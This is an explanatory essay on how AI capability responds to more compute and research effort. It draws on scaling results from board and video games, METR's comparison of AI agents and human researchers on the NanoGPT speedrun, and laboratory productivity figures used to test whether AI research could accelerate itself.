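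On the straight part of the curve, ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A model with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones compares this to a game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. Jones had wondered whether ratings would jump when a model learned some key insight, but found no jumps.

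Neumann and Gros repeated the exercise with Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up four and five pieces respectively. The elasticity of strength to compute was 0.55 in both games, or about 220 points per tenfold increase in compute. The line again stayed straight until play was almost perfect.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to two single-player games, the shooting game Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. It creates ratings by giving every program the same set of levels and counting the higher score on each level as a win. Small experiments predicted ratings well at up to 100 times as much compute, but average game scores did not extrapolate well.

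| Game | Points per tenfold increase in compute | Expected score against an opponent with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 95% |
| Connect Four | 220 | 78% |
| Pentago | 220 | 78% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 78% |

The board-game studies used perfect or nearly perfect players for comparison, not people. Human play falls somewhere between random and perfect, and the line is straight for most of that distance, so there is no sign of a bend at human level, wherever that lies. This is the best evidence from games that human level has no special effect on returns to compute, but it comes from small games, where the best people may already be close to perfect.

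The slope also differs between games. Hex programs gained more than twice as much from compute as Connect Four programs, and Neumann and Gros could not explain why.

Returns to larger networks can change for reasons unrelated to human level. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that programs for draughts and for Oware, an African board game, got better as their networks grew and then got worse. Games of both kinds tend to reach a fairly small set of endings, so the same late positions come up often. The larger networks learned these positions better and the more important early ones worse. Perfect play does not explain the decline, because Oware programs with different training settings reached higher ratings.

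Zheng and colleagues found a smaller irregularity in Craftax. The best network size generally grew with compute, but at one stage it shrank. They attribute this to a known problem in which learning one part of a task hinders learning the others. They also doubt that any scaling law applies to every possible game.

### Draws and perfect play

Ratings themselves can bend near the top. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish at chess and 100 against Elmo, the leading shogi program.

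| | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Implied rating advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% | 100 |
| Shogi | 90 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 402 |

AlphaZero's results implied an Elo advantage at chess only a quarter as large as at shogi, even though it lost no games at chess and eight at shogi. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the Elo scale.

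Draws can shrink the rating gap between two chess programs even when the ratio of wins to losses stays the same. Suppose one program wins twice as many games as it loses. Without draws, it scores 67 per cent and is rated 120 points higher than its opponent. If 80 per cent of games are draws, it scores 53 per cent and is rated only 23 points higher. If draws became more common as chess programs improved, part of the slowdown after 2011 could come from the rating system.

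Perfect play is a firmer limit. The draughts program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 before he withdrew because of illness. By 1996 it was much stronger than any human, according to the University of Alberta, where it was built. In 2007 Chinook's researchers proved that both sides can force a draw from the opening position. No further research can get a program more than a draw against a perfect opponent, although it could still get better at beating imperfect ones.

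Returns also disappear if all that matters is beating people. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that strength can rise without limit in some games, while the win rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. If chess ratings for people and programs were comparable, the leading program of 2020 would score 98 per cent against Carlsen at his peak, and another 400 Elo points would raise this only to 99.8 per cent. A graph of wins against the best human would flatten just above human level even if Elo ratings kept rising in a straight line.

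### Changes of method

Developers sometimes change their methods around the time machines pass people, which can look like a change in returns. Learning from human games gives a program a good start, but Silver and colleagues suggest it may limit how well the program can eventually play. To test this, they trained two networks of the same design, one to predict expert moves and the other through self-play. The network trained on expert moves was better at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours.

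If a developer trained a program on human games until it reached human level and then switched to self-play, progress would slow as the human games became less useful and speed up after the switch. Someone who saw only the program's ratings might conclude that superhuman programs were easier to improve.

Most of AlphaGo Zero's 1,446-point Elo lead over AlphaGo Lee could have come from better networks rather than from training without human games. Silver and colleagues trained old and new network designs on the same games and found that one design change added over 600 points and another around 600. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it combined AlphaGo Zero's basic design with human games and hand-chosen features. It was only 327 points weaker than AlphaGo Zero and more than 1,100 points above Ke Jie, so starting with human examples did not keep it near human level.

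### How far games resemble AI research

These records are most informative about how compute or better software increases capability, which is one link in the feedback loop. Even on that link, AI research differs from games. The rules of Go decide the winner however good the players are, so a program still gets reliable feedback after it surpasses the people who built it. AlphaGo Zero also played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move, whereas no laboratory could test new training methods on millions of large models in that time.

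Skill at a game is also much narrower than skill at research. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and Plaat notes in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. A straight line for each game does not show what happens to a system that needs many skills when some are far above human level and others are below it.

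AlphaGo Zero did reinvest its ability in one limited sense. Its network suggested moves, and a search of possible continuations improved on them. Training the network to imitate the improved moves made the next search stronger. Without the search, the final network had a rating of 3,055 instead of 5,185.

This loop carried the program far past human level, but its daily progress slowed as training went on. The slowdown shows that feedback from a system's own output need not lead to an explosion, even when the feedback is perfect. But better play improved only the training games, not the learning method, the size of the network or the number of chips, so the slowdown isn't evidence that a system able to improve those things would slow down too.

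In chess, capability does not feed back into research, because a stronger chess program is no better at writing chess programs. Human developers did that work both before and after 2006. Data on their effort is also scarce. Yudkowsky proposed explaining chess progress by computing power together with the time engineers had spent on the programs. The estimate of r for Stockfish partly does this by counting tests of proposed changes, but Stockfish was already superhuman. Without a similar record for the weaker programs of the 1980s and 1990s, nobody can tell whether each hour of human research produced more or less progress once the programs had surpassed their developers at chess.

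## What AI research agents and laboratory data show

AI research now has some of the data that chess lacks. Researchers have compared how much progress people and AI agents make on the same problem as spending rises, and laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own work.

### People and agents on the same problem

RE-Bench (2024) plots the progress of people and AI agents on continuously scored AI research tasks against time and money. Agents were ahead on small budgets and people on large ones, so returns fell faster for agents.

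METR (2026) defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which the two curves cross, meaning that an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person at smaller budgets and worse value at larger ones.

METR wanted a problem that experts had worked on for a long time, because an agent may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the best existing algorithms. It chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 2.

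METR interviewed two leading contributors to estimate how much human effort the improvements took. They had spent about 142 hours on six records that together improved training time by 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours from all the code changes, which gave 10 hours for each 1 per cent. Because the model had underestimated the hours spent on the six records, METR scaled the model's estimates up by 58 per cent, to 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500 for each 1 per cent.

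The cost of each 1 per cent improvement stayed surprisingly steady while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, doubling efficiency. In the single-parameter model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so a constant cost would require an infinite r. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range. The estimates are also too rough to rule out ordinary values of r. If the cost actually rose by half over that doubling, r would be about 1.7.

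Human returns fell considerably over the whole contest. In the first 18 records, each 1 per cent gain cost only about $200, because contributors were mostly borrowing techniques that other researchers had invented. The cost then rose about twelvefold. Part of this increase comes from not counting the original inventors' work, and none of it comes from AI reaching human level.

### Where the agents stalled

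METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and access to 32 GPUs for five days. The models started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. METR reran their solutions many times to separate real improvements from lucky runs.

| Model | Real improvement | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

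At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4 per cent. Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3 per cent when the curves crossed at $3,300, and the rest of its budget added only about 0.2 percentage points. The apple-picking model predicts this kind of stall.

The exact shape of the agents' curves is less certain. METR describes them as L-shaped, but also reports that the newer models gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of spending, well into the thousands of dollars. If gains kept following that pattern, progress would slow but never stop, whereas the apple-picking model has a ceiling. Telling the two apart would take longer runs, and the next doubling alone would cost another $10,000.

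Newer models stalled later. The two weakest stalled almost immediately, and the other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. But The Decoder notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so the study cannot show whether the trend has continued. If a future agent's returns fall no faster than people's, the curves will never cross and the horizon will be infinite. A slightly better agent could therefore have a far longer horizon, even without a jump in returns.

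The comparison also treats costs unevenly, because METR left GPU costs out of the human figure, while experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' spending. METR thinks cheaper experiments would change the horizons little, because the agents' curves were already nearly flat when they crossed the human line. The assumed cost of human work matters much more. If people need $1,000 for each 1 per cent improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. Record 78 also included some earlier work by AI, which had probably already made some of the improvements that are easy for agents.

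Some of the gains were of little use to anyone else. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. Those changes amount to improvements of about 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, which people could have achieved for about $2,250 and $1,250. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings, but it also found a better way to load data, which the maintainer admired.

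People found deeper ideas in the same contest. METR (2026) studied its first 77 records and classed one, a training method called Muon, as a breakthrough because developers of much larger models later adopted it.

### Karpathy's two-day run

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on his code for training a small language model. The agent had one GPU, and each trial took about five minutes. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11 per cent. It tried about 35 changes for each one it kept, and each kept change cut training time by a little over half a per cent on average.

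This was about seven times the improvement that Opus 4.8 made in the NanoGPT contest, with far less hardware, probably because Karpathy's code had not been through two years of public competition. People also needed much less effort to find improvements early in the NanoGPT contest than later. An agent's returns therefore depend on how many easy improvements remain as well as on its capability.

Karpathy said the changes were real and that he had missed them himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. The totals do not show whether the agent's progress slowed. It might have found the 20 changes at a steady rate, or found most of them in the first 100 attempts.

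### Agents that passed the human mark

In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents stayed ahead of people on a large budget. Both studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of computing power.

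At METR's wage of $150 an hour, two people working 40 hours each would cost $12,000, so the budgets were similar. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. We also don't know how much more the two people would have achieved with a second week.

Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

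The person doubled the code's speed 2 times, the first model 1.6 times and the later model 5.7 times, so progress on this task continued past the person's result. But that result is what one person can do in a working day, and a team with several months might do much better. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the original code can be improved. The test also does not record how much more research and computing power went into the later model, so it cannot be used to calculate the returns to either.

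### The 15 per cent threshold

These experiments cover single tasks. Cunningham and colleagues used broader data to estimate whether the whole feedback loop is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. The loop's strength is the product of three numbers, and it must be above 1.

| Part of the loop | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research, r | 1 | efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments all roughly triple each year |
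| Effect of efficiency on capability | 6.5 | rise in ECI scores with training compute |
| Effect of capability on research effort | unknown | must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15 |

Because they define capability as e^ECI, the last number is roughly the percentage by which one more ECI point raises research effort. The threshold is therefore about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

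No one has measured this directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the 16-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's researchers later reported that AI let them produce about four times as much. Spreading this gain evenly over the 16 points gives

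ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 per cent per point. The strength of the loop is then 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, a little over half of what it needs to be.

The same calculation works for other reports of higher productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The table assumes a 16-point rise in every row.

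| Evidence | Gain | Rise in research effort per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey, low end | 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| METR survey, high end | 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| Anthropic poll | 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| Code merged at Anthropic | 8 times | 13% | 0.84 |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | about 12 times | 15% | 1 |

Even the code figure falls short, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the real gain, since it measures quantity and not quality.

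These are averages over 16 points, however, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising. If the fourfold figure is right, the averages probably understate the current strength of the loop. For example, if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the loop would already be at the threshold.

The same calculation can also test newer models. Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, or about seven points every six months. To stay at the threshold over seven points, research effort would have to rise almost threefold. Staff who reported a fourfold gain at the start would need to report a nearly twelvefold gain at the end. If they reported a sixfold gain instead, the effect would be about 6 per cent per point.

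No laboratory has published a figure like that for its newest models. In the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's effect on the pace of internal research was "in line with current trends". In its report on Opus 5, it had also judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### How firm the threshold is

The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain, mainly because estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. This table holds growth in research effort at threefold a year and the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5.

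| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (the largest training runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the value used) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (another estimate for all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest efficiency estimate, a fourfold productivity gain would put the loop above the threshold at which AI progress sustains its own acceleration. The conclusion that progress has not yet reached that threshold therefore depends on the efficiency estimate as well as the survey.

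The threshold also depends on the value of 6.5, which is probably too high. A value of 5 would raise the threshold to 20 per cent. Two members of the team, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### Why the survey figure may be too high

The fourfold figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

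Faster work is also not always more valuable. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its survey. People with AI often take on extra tasks that would not be worth the effort without it. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of research would exaggerate their value, because nobody would have spent four years on them.

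The poll also covers only labour, which is one input to research. If labour has the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill gave it, a fourfold gain multiplies research effort by only about 1.6. This reduces the effect per ECI point from 9 per cent to 3 per cent.

A correction in the other direction comes from an experiment which found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers slower. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reduced output by a fifth, the rise to fourfold output would be a fivefold gain, or 10 per cent per point. This correction is much smaller than the one for labour's share.

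The original calculation also mixes two models, because the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Each additional point for Mythos Preview would lower the estimate by about half a percentage point.

### What spending on agents reveals

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the effect of capability on research effort, from laboratories' spending. The effect equals γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers and γ measures how useful a more capable model is compared with more copies of the existing one. If γ is 0.2, a 1 per cent rise in capability is as useful as 0.2 per cent more copies. The method assumes that laboratories spend efficiently, so that an input's share of spending reflects its contribution.

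Older research implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 when capability is measured as e^ECI. If γ is 0.3, the loop reaches the threshold only when just over half of research spending goes to running AI researchers. If γ is 0.15, even spending the whole research budget on them would fall slightly short. These values may be out of date because they come from studies of earlier models and different tasks.

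OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it started at 1 per cent or less. It could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which would have very different implications for the loop. If γ stayed the same and the share of total spending rose about as fast as the share of compute, the effect of capability on research effort also grew about a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that returns at this link are rising, but it does not show whether they are near the threshold.

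The same increase could also lower r, because more AI labour counts as more research effort. Suppose running AI researchers had a 10 per cent weight in research effort and grew a hundredfold over those six months, while staff and compute for experiments grew at their usual rate. If efficiency still grew at its usual rate, r would be about 0.6 instead of 1. Cunningham and colleagues leave the increase out of their calculation because nobody outside the laboratories knows the correct weight.

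OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at public prices. That is about half the daily wage that METR assumes for a junior researcher. The heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 a day. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that people worked, whereas before June they had worked less in total than people did.

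These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, not how much faster they make discoveries. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects bottlenecks to make overall progress slower than its measures of activity suggest.

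Anthropic similarly considers Opus 5 "not close to substituting" for its research staff, and rates Fable 5.1 well below that staff. These models are still subhuman at AI research as a whole, even if they are superhuman at some parts of it. The laboratory data therefore show how returns change as AI approaches human level at research, but do not directly measure returns above it.

### Choosing what to do next

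Research taste may determine when AI reaches human level at the whole job of research. Anthropic tested a small part of it, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Models received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, with access to the session's outcome, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

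In November 2025 Opus 4.5 beat the human choice in 51 per cent of cases, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did so in 64 per cent. The 13-point rise is about twice the sampling error expected with only 129 cases, if the two results are treated as independent. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its staff had made poor decisions, so a score above 50 per cent does not mean that the model had better research taste than they did. On 127 other moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If weak and strong decisions were equally common, a model that won 64 per cent of the time against weak ones and 20 per cent against strong ones would win 42 per cent overall. It would win more than half only if more than about 68 per cent of human decisions were weak.

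The test also covers only the next step in a project that someone else has chosen. A model could be good at fixing a failed experiment and still be poor at deciding which project to start. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing problems.

### Problems people had left open

Mathematics provides some evidence of what AI can do on problems that people have not solved. In October 2026 OpenAI released the results of giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The model solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems, and an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a subscription product.

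The model's progress on such a list suggests that returns in mathematics don't fall to nothing at the limit of human knowledge. But open problems vary widely in difficulty, and some may have stayed open because few people had tried them. The mathematician Terence Tao made this point about earlier AI results on problems posed by Paul Erdős. In remarks that Cunningham and Shetty quote, he credited AI with solving the easiest problems in a long list. AI had helped to solve about 50, and about 600 remained.

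That is a success rate of about 8 per cent, close to OpenAI's 9 per cent. The problems, the models and the amount of effort all differed, so the similarity does not show that returns stayed constant between the two.

A single success rate gives one point on a returns curve, and many curves pass through that point. The table shows three possibilities for OpenAI's model if it had put half or twice as much effort into every problem.

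| Returns to further effort | Half the effort | Actual effort | Twice the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes rise in proportion to effort | 4.7% | 9.3% | 18.6% |
| Each doubling adds two percentage points | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| The model has already solved everything it can | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

The actual result fits all three. The three-hour figure does not help to choose between them, because it is an average for successful results and leaves out the time spent on failures.

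Finding the slope would require at least one more measurement on the same problems, with either more thinking time or a different model. Only a comparison between models would show how success changes with capability, because changing the thinking time measures the effect of extra effort on one model. To estimate returns to research from that comparison, OpenAI would also have to say how much more research and computing power went into one model than the other. Determining whether the slope itself was changing would require a third measurement.

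One public table in mathematics does track progress on the same problems over time. It lists the best known answers to 126 versions of the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of connections and any two points are only a few steps apart. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, spread over 80 of the versions. That is an average of 2.4 records for each version that changed, so a new record often left room for another.

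DeBardeleben does not claim that AI caused this surge, and older updates to the table are incomplete. In a count of records, a network one point larger than the previous record also counts the same as one twice as large. To estimate returns, researchers would need the size of each improvement and the computing power used to find it, including the power used on searches that found nothing.
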